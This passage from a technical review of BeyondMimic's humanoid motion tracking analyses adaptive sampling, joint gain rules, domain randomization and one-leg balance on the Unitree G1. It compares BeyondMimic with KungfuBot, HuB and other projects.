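| Swallow balance (on one leg) | 2,800 | 1,800 |
| dance1_subject1 | failed at the cartwheel | 8,000 |
| dance2_subject1 | failed at a spinning jump | 9,000 |
| fightAndSports1_subject1 | failed at a balance | 10,000 |

The three policies that failed without adaptive sampling trained for 30,000 iterations, at least three times as many as their counterparts needed with it. One failed at a balance, so the hard seconds of a recording are not always the fast ones. Both short clips converged without adaptive sampling, and using it shortened their training by less, as expected.

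The table reports no repeated runs or measure of spread. Reinforcement learning starts from random network weights and adds random variation to the actions, so two runs with identical settings can learn at different speeds. Part of the difference between 1,800 and 2,800 iterations could be luck. The result for the long recordings is harder to attribute to luck, because all three show large differences in the same direction. Still, a second run of each would have helped check this. Amadio and Mingo Hoffman (2026), in *What Matters in Humanoid General Motion Tracking?*, repeated their comparisons of other design choices with a second random seed and found consistent trends.

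The criterion is also all or nothing. A policy that performs everything except the cartwheel is marked "failed", just like one that falls every ten seconds. If a recording has ten hard moments and the policy gets through each of them 90% of the time, it will complete the whole recording in only about 35% of attempts. A fairly small improvement in a few seconds can therefore turn a failure into a success. The table does not show how large the improvement was or whether adaptive sampling made the robot's movements more accurate.

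Liao and colleagues compared the complete adaptive sampler only with uniform sampling, so we don't know how much the backward weighting or the smoothing contributes. They also ran this comparison on only three of the 25 long recordings, each containing a movement that the robot failed to learn with uniform sampling. A recording of ordinary walking might not need adaptive sampling.

### What the training costs

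The August preprint doesn't report the graphics card, the number of simulated robots or the training hours for the tracking policies. HybridRobotics' instructions for the released code say users can train any LAFAN1 motion without tuning parameters, but they don't give a running time either.

The closest available comparison comes from Amadio and Mingo Hoffman, who trained G1 policies with 8,192 simulated robots on one NVIDIA RTX 4090, a graphics card for gaming computers. Each run of 20,000 PPO iterations took about 25 hours, or 4.5 seconds per iteration. At that speed, BeyondMimic's training would take roughly these times:

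| Training run | Iterations | Estimated time |
|---|---|---|
| Ronaldo celebration, adaptive | 1,500 | 2 hours |
| Long recordings, adaptive | 8,000–10,000 | 10–12.5 hours |
| Long recordings, uniform (failed) | 30,000 | 37.5 hours |

These estimates are rough because Amadio and Mingo Hoffman used different training software and their policy also processes ten past time steps, which adds computation. Still, the estimates suggest that training on one long recording takes about a night on a single card. If each of the 25 recordings needed about 9,000 iterations, training on all of them would take about twelve days on one card.

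Amadio and Mingo Hoffman used their 25 hours to train one policy for 11,151 motions, many of them slower than a cartwheel. Training separate policies takes much more computation per motion, though the amount is still modest for a university laboratory. Without adaptive sampling, the long recordings would have needed several times as much computation and, judging by the table, might still have failed.

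### Poor tracking without a fall

By late 2026, adaptive sampling was established in general motion tracking, according to *RedirectMimic* (2026). mujocolab's training library has its own reproduction of BeyondMimic, and its documentation, *Commands*, lists adaptive sampling alongside uniform sampling and always starting at the first frame. *OmniTrack* (2026) also sets sampling probabilities from the failures in each bin. But several groups have changed what the sampler counts.

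If the robot stays upright and roughly in position but moves its arms inaccurately, the failure rate does not rise and that second gets no extra practice. This matters more when robots interact, because one can keep its balance while losing the right position relative to its partner. *Rhythm* (2026), which trains pairs of humanoids, therefore uses a sampler that combines failures with tracking errors and interaction errors, although failures have 80% of the weight early in training.

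*RedirectMimic* deals with a related problem. It replaces the movement of selected joints in parts of a recording. A policy that keeps following the original movement in those parts may never fall, so failure rates would not reveal the mistake. The method therefore adds starting points in and just before the edited parts.

*Physics-Based Motion Tracking of Contact-Rich Interacting Characters* (2026) compares ways of choosing which clip a simulated character should practise. The success rate was 74.4% with uniform sampling and 91.8% when clips with a low tracking reward were chosen more often. Favouring clips with a low success rate also beat uniform sampling, but according to the paper, the reward gives a finer measure of difficulty than pass or fail. These results support adaptive sampling in general, though they come from sampling whole clips in simulation.

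A test on LAFAN1 found a much smaller benefit. *Stubborn* (Yang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) trained a single G1 policy to follow motions and get up after falls. To let the robot practise getting up, the training setup did not always end an attempt as soon as it fell. Each time step outside the limits ended the attempt with a probability of 0.5%, which gave the robot an average of four seconds to recover. The end of an attempt is therefore a poor guide to which second was hard, so the sampler uses the tracking error instead of failures.

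| *Stubborn*, average error | Without adaptive sampling | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Joint angles (0.001 rad) | 120.7 | 119.4 |
| Joint speeds (0.001 rad/s) | 548.5 | 541.5 |
| Joint acceleration (rad/s²) | 14.50 | 14.42 |

The improvements of about 1% or less are compatible with three policies failing outright, because the two experiments measure different things. Improving for two seconds hardly changes an average over several minutes, but it can decide whether the robot completes the dance. Attempts in *Stubborn* also often continue past a mistake, so the robot practises later parts of a motion even without a special sampler. Yang and colleagues designed a different sampler, so their result is weak evidence of how well BeyondMimic's would work in their setup.

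### Seconds the robot cannot perform

A more serious problem occurs when part of the reference motion is physically impossible for the robot. The policy always fails there, so the sampler keeps starting attempts near it. Suppose the robot fails 30% of the time at a cartwheel it could learn, and 100% of the time at an impossible moment elsewhere in the recording. If 10% of attempts are spread evenly over the recording, about 69% of all attempts would start at or just before the impossible moment and only 21% near the cartwheel.

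Later systems limit the damage in different ways. *X-WBC* caps the failure rate of any bin at 50 times the average and stops practising bins where at least 98% of attempts fail. *M3imic* (2026) caps the sampling probability. *ComplexMimic* (2026) practises a motion less when the policy stops improving at it. The last method can in principle distinguish a hard motion from an impossible one, but a policy may also stop improving for a while before it learns a difficult skill.

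BeyondMimic's formula has no such limit. It seems not to have needed one on LAFAN1, since the policies for all 25 recordings reached the end in the second simulator. Film of a backflip is a worse source of motion data, because software that reconstructs movement from ordinary video can make a person appear to float before landing, which no robot can reproduce.

Lei, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *KungfuAthleteBot*, tested adaptive sampling on exactly this kind of motion. They reconstructed a backflip from video of a martial artist and found that adaptive sampling kept starting the robot in mid-air poses from which it could not continue, so the attempts stayed short. Their alternative favours moments when the body moves slowly. For each frame t, they add up the squared speeds of the joints and body parts to get a rough energy E_t, then choose starting frames with probability proportional to

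exp(−max(E_t, E₀)),

where E₀ is the energy of the first frame. A frame whose energy is 5 higher than another's is less than 1% as likely to be chosen, provided both are above E₀. The robot therefore starts mostly before take-off or after landing and has to find its own way through the air. With this rule, it learned to follow the motion markedly earlier.

The comparison covers one backflip, and Lei and colleagues used a different learning algorithm from BeyondMimic's. They also describe BeyondMimic's sampler as based on tracking error, with a kernel whose width changes with that error, but Liao and colleagues' formula uses failure rates and a fixed number of bins. Their objection applies to both versions, because an impossible pose produces both large errors and repeated failures.

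Their rule would not help much with dance1_subject1, however, because it does not depend on how well the policy is doing, and a cartwheel is among the faster parts of a dance. Most attempts would start in slow passages spread over the three minutes, so the robot would again get little practice at the cartwheel.

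## Spin kicks and flip kicks: how stiff the joints should be

Kicks and spinning jumps need joints that push hard at take-off and give way on landing, all within about a second. In the August 2025 preprint, the G1 performs a side kick and forward jumps with spins of 180 and 360 degrees. The November revision adds spin kicks, in which the robot turns as it kicks, and flip kicks, which combine a kick with a somersault. All of these motions use the same joint settings.

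### From a target angle to a torque

Fifty times a second, the policy sends each joint a target angle, or setpoint, and a simpler and faster controller turns it into a torque. *SENTINEL* (2025), on a system that turns language into movements of the G1, writes out the robot's standard formula:

τ = k_p (q_target − q) − k_d q̇,

where τ is the torque, q_target the setpoint, q the joint's present angle and q̇ its speed. The joint behaves like a spring with a damper. The stiffness k_p determines how hard the motor pulls for each radian between the joint and its setpoint, and the damping k_d determines how strongly it resists movement.

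This controller runs at 200 Hz in *SENTINEL* and at 500 Hz in *From Generated Human Videos to Physically Plausible Robot Trajectories* (2025), another project with the G1. The torque therefore changes four to ten times between policy commands. During a landing, the floor can bend the robot's knee before the next command arrives. For up to 20 milliseconds, the knee's response depends only on its stiffness, damping and last setpoint.

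### Why stiff joints suit animation but not robots

DeepMimic's simulated character learned a spin kick from a single recording, as Robohub's *towards a virtual stuntman* describes. Animation researchers often make such a character's joints very stiff, so its limbs move almost exactly to the positions the policy sets. As long as the limbs touch nothing, controlling them is little more than choosing poses.

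Stiff joints cause problems on a real robot because its sensors are noisy and its gearboxes can break. The table compares the spring part of the torque for a stiff joint and a soft one.

| Situation | Stiffness 400 N m/rad | Stiffness 40 N m/rad |
|---|---|---|
| The sensor misreads the angle by 0.01 rad | 4 N m of unwanted torque | 0.4 N m |
| A landing bends the joint 0.2 rad away from its setpoint | 80 N m against the bend | 8 N m |
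| Distance to the setpoint when the joint pulls with 20 N m | 0.05 rad (3°) | 0.5 rad (29°) |

Sensor errors change from moment to moment, so in a stiff joint they make the motor shake. On landing, a stiff leg passes the shock to the gears and the rest of the body, whereas a soft leg bends and absorbs some of it. Damping also resists the bend, which helps keep the soft leg from collapsing. With a damping of 2.5 N m s/rad, a knee bending at 10 radians per second meets an extra 25 N m of resistance.

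The last row of the table shows why the policy's previous action is a useful input. The policy can infer the torque, and so whether a leg is carrying weight, from the last setpoint and the joint's angle and speed. In a soft joint, 20 N m corresponds to an easily measured gap of half a radian between the setpoint and the angle, but in a very stiff joint the gap is so small that sensor noise hides it. Liao and colleagues list this loss of information as a drawback of stiff joints, along with noise and hard impacts.

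### Stiffness and damping from the motor's inertia

Liao and colleagues therefore use fairly soft joints and compute both gains from the motor:

k_p = I ω² and k_d = 2 I ζ ω.

I is the motor's effective inertia at the joint, equal to the rotor's inertia times the square of the gear ratio. The gears make a small rotor much harder to turn from the joint side. With a gear ratio of 16, a rotor with an inertia of 0.00004 kg m² has an effective inertia of about 0.01 kg m² at the joint.

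The natural frequency ω is how fast the motor would swing back and forth on its spring without damping. BeyondMimic sets it to 10 Hz, which is 2π × 10 ≈ 62.8 radians per second. The damping ratio ζ describes how the swing dies away. When ζ is 1, called critical damping, the joint returns to its setpoint as fast as it can without overshooting. Below 1, it overshoots and swings back. BeyondMimic uses 2, so the joint approaches its setpoint more slowly than it would at 1.

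For a joint with I = 0.01 kg m², the rules give

k_p = 0.01 × 62.8² ≈ 39.5 N m/rad

k_d = 2 × 0.01 × 2 × 62.8 ≈ 2.5 N m s/rad.

The rules come from earlier work by Raibert and colleagues, who used a damping ratio of 1. Liao and colleagues doubled it because I leaves out the limb. A hip motor has to swing a whole leg as well as its own rotor, so the true inertia is larger than the one in the formula. If the total inertia is J, the joint's actual damping ratio is

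ζ_actual = ζ √(I/J),

and its actual frequency falls by the same factor. With ζ = 2, the joint is critically damped when J is four times I.

If the joint in the example also moves 2 kg of leg centred 25 cm from its axis, the leg adds 0.125 kg m² of inertia, more than twelve times the motor's own.

| Total inertia | Actual frequency | Actual damping ratio if ζ = 1 | Actual damping ratio if ζ = 2 |
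|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 kg m² (motor alone) | 10 Hz | 1 | 2 |
| 0.04 kg m² | 5 Hz | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.135 kg m² (motor and leg) | 2.7 Hz | 0.27 | 0.54 |

With the leg attached and a fixed setpoint, this joint would overshoot by about 41% with ζ = 1 and about 13% with ζ = 2. The policy can correct for the remaining 13% because it sends a new setpoint every 20 milliseconds. No fixed value of ζ could be exactly right throughout a kick, since a straight leg is harder to swing than a bent one and a standing leg has to move the whole body.

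*Tutorial 3*, an actuator guide on the forum of the robotics company Menlo, also uses 10 Hz and a ratio of 2. It derives the rules by treating the joint as a spring and damper attached to the motor's inertia, but explains the damping more generally, as a way to keep the joint stable and reduce oscillation. It calls 10 Hz fast, whereas Liao and colleagues call it relatively low. Both descriptions make sense, because a bare motor responds quickly at 10 Hz, but the joint is soft compared with those of animated characters, and a limb slows it further.

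### What an action of 1 means

The policy's raw output for a joint is a number a, which the program converts into a setpoint:

q_target = q̄ + α a, with α = 0.25 τ_max / k_p.

Here q̄ is the joint's angle in a fixed standing pose, and τ_max is the largest torque the joint may use. If the joint in the example has a maximum of 80 N m, α is 0.25 × 80 / 39.5 ≈ 0.51 radians. An action of 1 then moves the setpoint 0.51 radians, or 29 degrees, from the standing pose. If the joint is at rest in that pose, the motor applies 39.5 × 0.51 ≈ 20 N m, a quarter of its maximum, and an action of 4 would produce the full 80 N m.

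With this scaling, the same action value corresponds to about the same fraction of the torque limit in a strong hip as in a weak wrist. This also helps early in training, when the policy's actions are mostly random. In the G1 Moves project, Experiential Technologies starts the random variation at a standard deviation of 1, so each joint typically tries torques around a quarter of its limit. With one fixed angle for all joints, the same variation could be too weak to move the hip but violent at the wrist.

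Liao and colleagues assume that the robot mostly touches the ground in poses near the standing one, and that its designers gave the more heavily loaded joints stronger motors. A deep crouch before a jump does not fit the first assumption. If the knee in the example is bent 1 radian further than in the standing pose, an action of 0 applies a torque of 39.5 N m towards straightening it. The policy has to learn such offsets, and it can do so because it receives the joint angles.

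The setpoint may also lie beyond the angles the joint can reach. Suppose the robot lands on an almost straight leg, with the knee 0.1 radians from its mechanical stop, and the knee needs 60 N m to keep the leg from folding. The setpoint must then be 60 / 39.5 ≈ 1.5 radians ahead of the knee's current angle, far past the stop. If the program limited setpoints to the joint's range, the spring could supply only 0.1 × 39.5 ≈ 4 N m, and the robot would fall. The knee doesn't have to hit the stop, because the robot's weight pushes the other way. BeyondMimic therefore leaves setpoints unlimited and applies its joint-limit penalty to the joint's real angle.

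The joint rarely reaches its setpoint. Even with no limb attached, the example motor covers only about 23% of the distance to a new setpoint before the next one arrives, so the setpoints work more like torque commands than target poses.

### Gains chosen joint by joint

Many projects instead list a stiffness and a damping for each joint. *From Generated Human Videos to Physically Plausible Robot Trajectories* reports Unitree's defaults for the G1. *KungfuBot* (Xie, Han and colleagues, 2025) lists different values for the same robot. The last column below shows the values from applying BeyondMimic's rule to the G1's motors.

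| Stiffness in N m/rad | Unitree's defaults | *KungfuBot* | BeyondMimic's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hip | 200 | 100 | 40 or 99, depending on the axis |
| Knee | 300 | 150 | 99 |
| Ankle | 40 | 40 | 29 |
| Waist | not listed separately | 400 | 29 or 40, depending on the axis |
| Shoulder and elbow | 100 | 50 to 100 | 14 |

BeyondMimic has the softest joints in every row, although the difference is small at the ankle and one axis of the hip. But its damping is not always lower. The rule gives the knee 6.3 N m s/rad, compared with 4 in *KungfuBot* and 6 in Unitree's defaults.

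A full list of gains for 29 joints has 58 entries, or about half that if left and right match. The rule calculates them from two chosen numbers, 10 Hz and 2, and motor data that an engineer can look up. A third number, 0.25, sets all the action scales. If someone changes a motor or moves to another robot, they can recalculate the gains from the new inertia without more trial and error. The three numbers are still judgements, and Liao and colleagues call the rule a heuristic.

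BeyondMimic also reports no experiment that isolates the effect of its rule for setting joint gains. The August preprint does not compare a damping ratio of 2 with 1, or soft joints with stiff ones. Xie and colleagues had a real G1 perform kicks with a waist 10 to 14 times as stiff as the rule would make it, so the rule is not necessary for a kick. The rule's main advantage is that nobody has to choose gains again for the next motion or joint.

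### *KungfuBot* and its side kick

Xie and colleagues, from several universities and China Telecom's artificial intelligence institute, TeleAI, presented *KungfuBot* at NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine-learning conference. Like BeyondMimic, it trains a separate policy for each motion. BeyondMimic's side kick comes from KungfuBot's motion collection.

Xie and colleagues recover many of their motions from ordinary video and first remove those that no robot could perform. For each frame, they estimate the body's centre of mass and its centre of pressure, the point where the ground's push effectively acts. A pose is unstable if the two are far apart horizontally. The method allows temporary instability, as in a kick or jump, but rejects clips that start or end unstable or stay unstable for too long. It rejected four of the ten clips in a test. They trained policies on the rejected clips anyway,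 and the best lasted on average for only 54% of its clip.

The method's other main part adapts the reward to each motion. Its tracking terms have the same exponential form as BeyondMimic's,

r = exp(−x/σ),

where x is the squared error and σ, the tolerance, takes the place of BeyondMimic's σ². The slope of this curve at an error x is exp(−x/σ)/σ, and it is steepest when σ equals x. A tolerance near the policy's present error therefore gives the strongest incentive to improve. During training, the program keeps a moving average x̂ of the error and updates

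σ ← min(σ, x̂).

The tolerance shrinks as the policy improves and can never grow. Under simplifying assumptions, Xie and colleagues prove that the best tolerance equals the average error of the finished policy. Their program ended with a position tolerance of 0.0010 for a roundhouse kick and 0.0025 for a Bruce Lee pose. In BeyondMimic's notation, these are error scales of about 3 cm and 5 cm, compared with its fixed 30 cm.

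Xie and colleagues argue that no single fixed tolerance suits every motion. They compared their adaptive tolerance with four fixed settings on four motions. The table gives the average position error in millimetres, including drift across the floor. "UpperBound" is a fixed setting close to the largest tolerances the adaptive version arrived at.

| Motion | Adaptive | "UpperBound" | Worst fixed setting |
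|---|---|---|---|
| Jab punches | 44 | 46 | 64 |
| Charleston dance | 95 | 87 | 359 |
| Roundhouse kick | 53 | 55 | 77 |
| Bruce Lee's pose | 196 | 251 | 470 |

A badly chosen tolerance clearly hurts performance, especially in the dance. But "UpperBound" did about as well as the adaptive version on three motions, and on the fourth its results varied so much between training runs that the difference may be chance. A well-chosen fixed tolerance can therefore work, although an engineer would have had to run the adaptive version first to find these values. BeyondMimic's results also suggest that a fixed tolerance can work, though its main test in simulation is whether the policy reaches the end, which demands less precision than an error in millimetres.

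The side kick is in *KungfuBot*'s "hard" group, along with a front kick, the roundhouse kick and a 360-degree spin. Xie and colleagues trained each policy three times and tested it in 1,000 simulated attempts. They also retrained two earlier systems, OmniH2O and ExBody2, separately for each motion.

| Average position error in simulation (mm) | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| *KungfuBot*, including drift | 53 | 126 | 290 |
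| OmniH2O, including drift | 234 | 434 | 446 |
| ExBody2, including drift | 588 | 620 | 690 |
| *KungfuBot*, relative to the robot's root | 28 | 49 | 125 |
| OmniH2O, relative to the robot's root | 104 | 151 | 148 |

*KungfuBot* is far ahead on the easy and medium motions. On the hard ones, its lead over OmniH2O is less certain because its error relative to the root has a standard deviation of 54 mm. The error also varies widely between kicks, which the average doesn't show. The roundhouse kick had an error of only 53 mm with drift included, so if the four hard motions count equally, the other three averaged about 370 mm. Xie and colleagues give no separate figure for the side kick.

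They did perform it on a physical G1, but they measured accuracy on hardware with Tai Chi, a slow motion, which they ran ten times. The error relative to the root was 37 mm on the robot and 33 mm in the simulator MuJoCo. BeyondMimic's robot did the side kick five times in a row with no visible loss of quality. Liao and colleagues didn't measure the error for that kick either, so the two performances can't be ranked.

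*BeyondMimic* contrasts its method with *KungfuBot*'s hand-crafted randomization for single short motions. The contrast is fair about length, since *KungfuBot*'s 13 clips have between 145 and 610 frames, so they last seconds rather than minutes. It is less fair about tuning, because *KungfuBot* lists one set of gains, reward weights and randomization ranges for the whole collection, and the tolerance adjusts automatically to each motion. *KungfuBot*'s setup is more elaborate, though, with 21 reward terms, including penalties for stumbling and foot slip, and each policy took 27 hours to train on an RTX 4090.

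### Kicks, dances and karate from other projects

In *mjlab*, Zakka, Liao and colleagues (2026) describe mujocolab's training library, which includes BeyondMimic's method as one of three example tasks. The library replaces the original simulator with MuJoCo Warp, a version of MuJoCo that simulates thousands of robots on one graphics card. The researchers show a triple spin kick but do not say that it ran on a physical robot. Liao and Koushil Sreenath worked on both BeyondMimic and *mjlab*, so this is only partly an outside reproduction.

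mujocolab's *mjlab example* (2025) provides the files for a double spin kick. The motion comes from MimicKit, a collection by DeepMimic's first author, Xue Bin Peng. It is a repeating cycle that begins and ends mid-movement, so the conversion program adds half-second transitions from and to a safe standing pose. Without them, someone would have to start the physical robot in the middle of a kick. The whole motion then lasts about 3.7 seconds. The example trains with 4,096 simulated robots for up to 20,000 iterations, many more than the 1,500 that BeyondMimic needed for the similarly short Ronaldo celebration, but 20,000 is a preset limit and says little about when the robot first managed the kick. mujocolab includes a trained policy and instructions for running it on a G1, but reports no result from a physical robot.

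*UniAct* (2025) removes the robot's orientation in the room from the reference and gives the policy the direction of gravity instead. The policy can still sense which way is up but no longer corrects its heading, which suits a system that generates new movements as it runs. *UniAct* trains its tracker on hours of motion with one set of hyperparameters. Lei and colleagues, who trained the backflip from video, also use BeyondMimic's tracking reward.

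G1 Moves is the largest of these reproductions, with 28 dance clips, 27 karate clips and 5 others. Experiential Technologies trained its 60 policies in mjlab and kept BeyondMimic's action scaling. The scales range from 0.0745 radians at the wrist to 0.5475 at some hip and waist joints. The formula gives the larger value for a hip motor with a maximum torque of 88 N m and a stiffness of 40.2 N m/rad. The project limits actions to between −10 and 10, but an action of 10 would require 2.5 times the joint's maximum torque, so the limit should rarely matter.

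G1 Moves penalizes self-collision much more heavily than BeyondMimic does. BeyondMimic subtracts 0.1 for each body in unwanted contact, while G1 Moves lists a penalty of 10 for any contact other than with the ground. G1 Moves also stops training early once at least 95% of attempts last the full ten seconds in three consecutive checks. Training all 60 policies took about 180 hours on one workstation graphics card, or about three hours per clip. In a representative dance, the robot's body parts were on average 4.2 cm from their targets, while its pelvis had drifted 16.7 cm from its intended position in the room.

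These errors come from simulation, and the documentation warns that nobody has validated the policies for safe use on a real robot. Dell's *Teaching a Robot to Dance* reports that the project's founder, Mitch Chaiet, has nevertheless run some of them on a physical G1 and demonstrated the robot for a Dell event. The article is partly advertising, since Dell sells the computer he trains on, and it does not say which clips ran or how often they succeeded. It quotes him on one failure: "Even a slightly slanted driveway causes the robot to fall over." The project's list of random variations includes the robot's balance point, its joint sensors and the grip of the floor, but not the floor's slope.

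## Standing on one leg: how much to randomize the simulator

In the Swallow Balance, the G1 stands on one foot and tips forward until its torso is horizontal, forming a T. In the single-leg stand, it balances on one foot while upright. Neither motion needs speed or much power, but both leave the robot a very small area to stand on. *A Change of Frame Makes the Capture Point Proprioceptive* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the distance from the middle of the G1's foot to its side edge as less than 3 cm.

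Whether the robot can stay on that foot depends on its speed as well as its position. Roboticists combine the two in the capture point,

ξ = c + ċ/ω₀, with ω₀ = √(g/h),

where c is the horizontal position of the centre of mass, ċ its velocity, h its height and g the acceleration of gravity. In a simple pendulum model, the robot can come to rest over its foot only if ξ lies within the foot. With the centre of mass 0.7 m up, ω₀ is about 3.7 per second. If the centre of mass is exactly over the middle of the foot but drifts sideways at 0.1 m/s, the capture point is already 2.7 cm from the middle. Swinging the arms gains the robot a little room, but with a slightly faster drift it usually has to hop or put the other foot down.

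Model errors that hardly matter when walking can use up much of this margin. For example, if the policy relies on an ankle sensor that is off by 0.01 radians (about half a degree), the centre of mass ends up 7 mm from where it should be.

### Training on many slightly different robots

ASAP reduced such errors by correcting the simulator with recordings from the real robot. BeyondMimic uses domain randomization, which gives each simulated robot slightly different physics. Training then looks for the policy π with the highest average reward over all the variations,

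max E_z[ J(π, z) ],

where z stands for the randomized quantities, such as the grip of the floor. If the policy copes with the whole range, it should also cope with the real robot, provided the real values lie somewhere inside it.

The policy doesn't receive z, so it has to compromise. Suppose the best sideways lean depends on where the torso's mass lies, and could be anywhere between −w and +w. If the policy can't infer the true value, it does best by choosing the middle, and its average squared error is w²/3. Doubling the range quadruples that error. A real policy can sense the robot starting to tip and correct its lean, so its error is smaller, but a wider range still increases it. A policy that has to stay upright on slippery floors may also learn gentler push-offs and use them on floors with good grip. Too much variation therefore makes a policy's movements more cautious and less like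 the reference.

Liao and colleagues blame excessive randomization for some of the jitter and poor motion quality in earlier work, and they randomized only a few properties themselves. They report no experiments with wider or narrower ranges. NVIDIA's *Domain Randomization & Sim2Sim*, the documentation for a reimplementation of BeyondMimic's tracker, recommends adding more sensor noise when in doubt, which is nearly the opposite advice. NVIDIA also found that randomization did not make training much harder, but gives no measurements.

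### BeyondMimic's short list

The August 2025 preprint lists four kinds of variation but not their ranges. The ranges below come from *モーショントラッキング設定(tracking_env_cfg.py)*, the guide to Unitree's version. NVIDIA uses the same ranges for friction, centre of mass and pushes.

| What varies | Range | Real error it stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Friction while the foot grips | 0.3 to 1.6 | Unknown floor and soles |
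| Friction while the foot slides | 0.3 to 1.2 | Unknown floor and soles |
| Default joint positions | ±0.01 rad (0.6°) | Joints calibrated slightly wrong |
| Torso's centre of mass | ±2.5 cm forwards, ±5 cm sideways and vertically | Parts that the robot's model misplaces or omits |
| Pushes | Every 1 to 3 s, up to 0.5 m/s horizontally and 0.2 m/s vertically, plus rotation | Bumps and anything else the simulator leaves out |

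The program draws the first four once for each simulated robot, at the start of training, and then keeps them fixed. It applies the joint error to both the angles the policy receives and the setpoints it sends, to imitate a badly calibrated joint. The guide also varies how much contacts bounce.

Some of these ranges are large for a robot on one leg. If the torso holds a quarter of the robot's mass, moving the torso's centre of mass by 5 cm moves the whole robot's centre of mass by 1.25 cm. Adding a 7 mm error from the ankle brings the shift to about 2 cm, which is about two thirds of the distance to the edge of the foot.

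Each push changes the robot's velocity instantly. In the pendulum model, the robot can withstand a sideways push of only about 0.11 m/s without a hop or a step, but the training pushes go up to 0.5 m/s, which moves the capture point by about 13 cm. If the program draws evenly from the range, nearly four pushes in five exceed the limit, so the policy gets a lot of practice at saving itself with a hop or a step. In the Swallow Balance, the raised foot is so high that putting it down would end the attempt under the 0.25 m rule for ankles, so the policy has to hop or shuffle on the standing foot.

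### HuB, a method built for balance

Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *HuB*, designed a whole training method around such poses. Koushil Sreenath worked on both *HuB* and BeyondMimic.

The method starts by repairing the reference motion, which the team reconstructs from video. It moves the whole body so that the standing foot no longer slides, and discards clips in which the centre of mass strays more than 20 cm from the middle of that foot. It also repeats the first and last frames, in which both feet are on the ground, until they last as long as the balance. This gives the robot time to settle before it lifts its leg.

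The reward then lets the policy depart from the human pose to keep its balance. The G1's centre of mass is in a different place from a person's, so copying a stable human pose exactly may tip the robot over. Zhang and colleagues set the error scale for body positions to 0.6 m, twice BeyondMimic's. They add a reward for keeping the centre of mass over the standing foot, a penalty for feet closer than 16 cm, and a penalty whenever a foot is on the ground when it should be raised, or raised when it should be on the ground. The contact penalty has a weight of 250, compared with 30 for matching the body positions, so a policy loses far more reward by putting its raised foot down than it could gain from an accurate pose.

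Training has two steps. A teacher policy learns with perfect information from the simulator, and a student learns to imitate it from what the robot can sense, including the last 25 time steps. The student also receives a false reading of the robot's tilt. Real orientation sensors tend to stay wrong in the same direction for a moment, so the error X follows

dX/dt = −θX + σε,

where ε is fresh random noise and θ pulls the error back towards zero. Zhang and colleagues use θ = 25 and σ = 250, in degrees. If the program updates the error 50 times a second, half of the old error carries over to the next step.

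*HuB* also randomizes more of the robot than BeyondMimic does:

| What varies | BeyondMimic (Unitree's version) | *HuB* |
|---|---|---|
| Friction | 0.3 to 1.6 | 2.5 to 3.5 |
| Torso's centre of mass | up to ±5 cm | ±10 cm |
| Mass of each body part | fixed | 70% to 130% |
| Joint stiffness and damping | fixed | 75% to 125% |
| Delay before a command takes effect | none listed | 20 to 60 ms |
| Random extra torque | none listed | 10% of the joint's limit |
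| Pushes | every 1 to 3 s, up to 0.5 m/s | every 1 s, up to 0.5 m/s |

The two friction ranges don't overlap. Some simulators average the friction of foot and floor, but with a floor friction of 1.0, *HuB*'s range would still be 1.75 to 2.25, which is very sticky. A policy trained this way gets little practice dealing with slips.

*HuB* lists a single set of reward weights, randomization ranges and hyperparameters, and tests them on five balance tasks. This doesn't support Liao and colleagues' claim that *HuB* relies on randomization and parameters tuned for each motion. Its settings are specialised for balance in general, and Zhang and colleagues say that parts of the method may not suit jumping or parkour. BeyondMimic's advantage is that its settings work for cartwheels and sprints as well as balance.

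### How steady *HuB* is

Zhang and colleagues tested each policy in 100 simulated attempts, with false tilt readings and pushes of up to 0.1 m/s every second. An attempt failed if the robot fell, touched the ground with the wrong foot or strayed more than 0.5 m from the reference on average. *HuB* succeeded in every attempt at the Swallow Balance and 97% of attempts at the single-leg stand. OmniH2O, an older general method that they retrained on the same motions, failed every attempt at the single-leg stand.

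On the physical G1, they ran each task five times:

| Task on the real G1 | *HuB* | OmniH2O | Average position error, *HuB* / OmniH2O |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swallow Balance | 4 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 38 / 120 mm |
| Bruce Lee's kick | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 28 / 81 mm |
| Single-leg stand | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 30 / 32 mm |
| Deep squat (on both feet) | 5 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 30 / 43 mm |

An average error can be misleading. On the single-leg stand, OmniH2O's error was almost as low as *HuB*'s, although its robot never lifted the leg. The error was low because most of the body was in the right place, but the policy had skipped the one part of the task that risked a fall. *HuB*'s robot also performed Bruce Lee's kick ten times in a row without a reset and recovered after someone kicked a football at it.

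To find out which parts of the method mattered, Zhang and colleagues changed them one at a time. These are the simulated results for the Swallow Balance:

| Version of *HuB* | Success | Slip of the standing foot | Position error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete method | 100% | 81 mm/s | 83 mm |
| Error scale of 0.3 m instead of 0.6 m | 99% | 107 mm/s | 90 mm |
| No penalty for wrong foot contacts | 74% | 93 mm/s | 104 mm |
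| No false tilt readings in training | 92% | 233 mm/s | 254 mm |
| No pushes | 90% | 103 mm/s | 98 mm |
| Pushes every 5 s, up to 1 m/s | 97% | 99 mm/s | 142 mm |

The last row is the most direct evidence here that badly chosen variation makes a policy follow its reference less closely. Rare, violent pushes made the policy more reliable than no pushes, but raised its position error by 45%. Frequent, gentler pushes gave the best results on every measure in the table. Part of the benefit of training with pushes and false readings is unsurprising, since the test included both.

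### Completing a balance and holding it still

BeyondMimic's G1 completed both balances on hardware with the same settings it used for everything else. Liao and colleagues acknowledge that their policies "may experience occasional recoveries", but they don't describe these recoveries or say how often they happened. They also don't report the number of attempts or measure foot slip, so the result shows only that the robot can finish the motion.

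*HuB*'s robot also made "minor foot adjustments" on hardware, Zhang and colleagues report. But their tests suggest that BeyondMimic's general reward makes the robot somewhat less steady. With BeyondMimic's error scale of 0.3 m, *HuB* still succeeded 99% of the time, but the standing foot slipped about a third faster. Without the contact penalty, which BeyondMimic lacks, a quarter of attempts failed. We can't use these figures to predict BeyondMimic's own results because the two methods differ in too many other ways.

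No published test compares BeyondMimic and *HuB* directly on these balances. Zhou and colleagues report that *HuB*'s developers released neither code nor trained policies, and their own balance benchmark does not include BeyondMimic. The shared settings are enough to complete a one-legged balance, but we don't know how much steadier a specialist policy would be.

### Balance and agility in one policy

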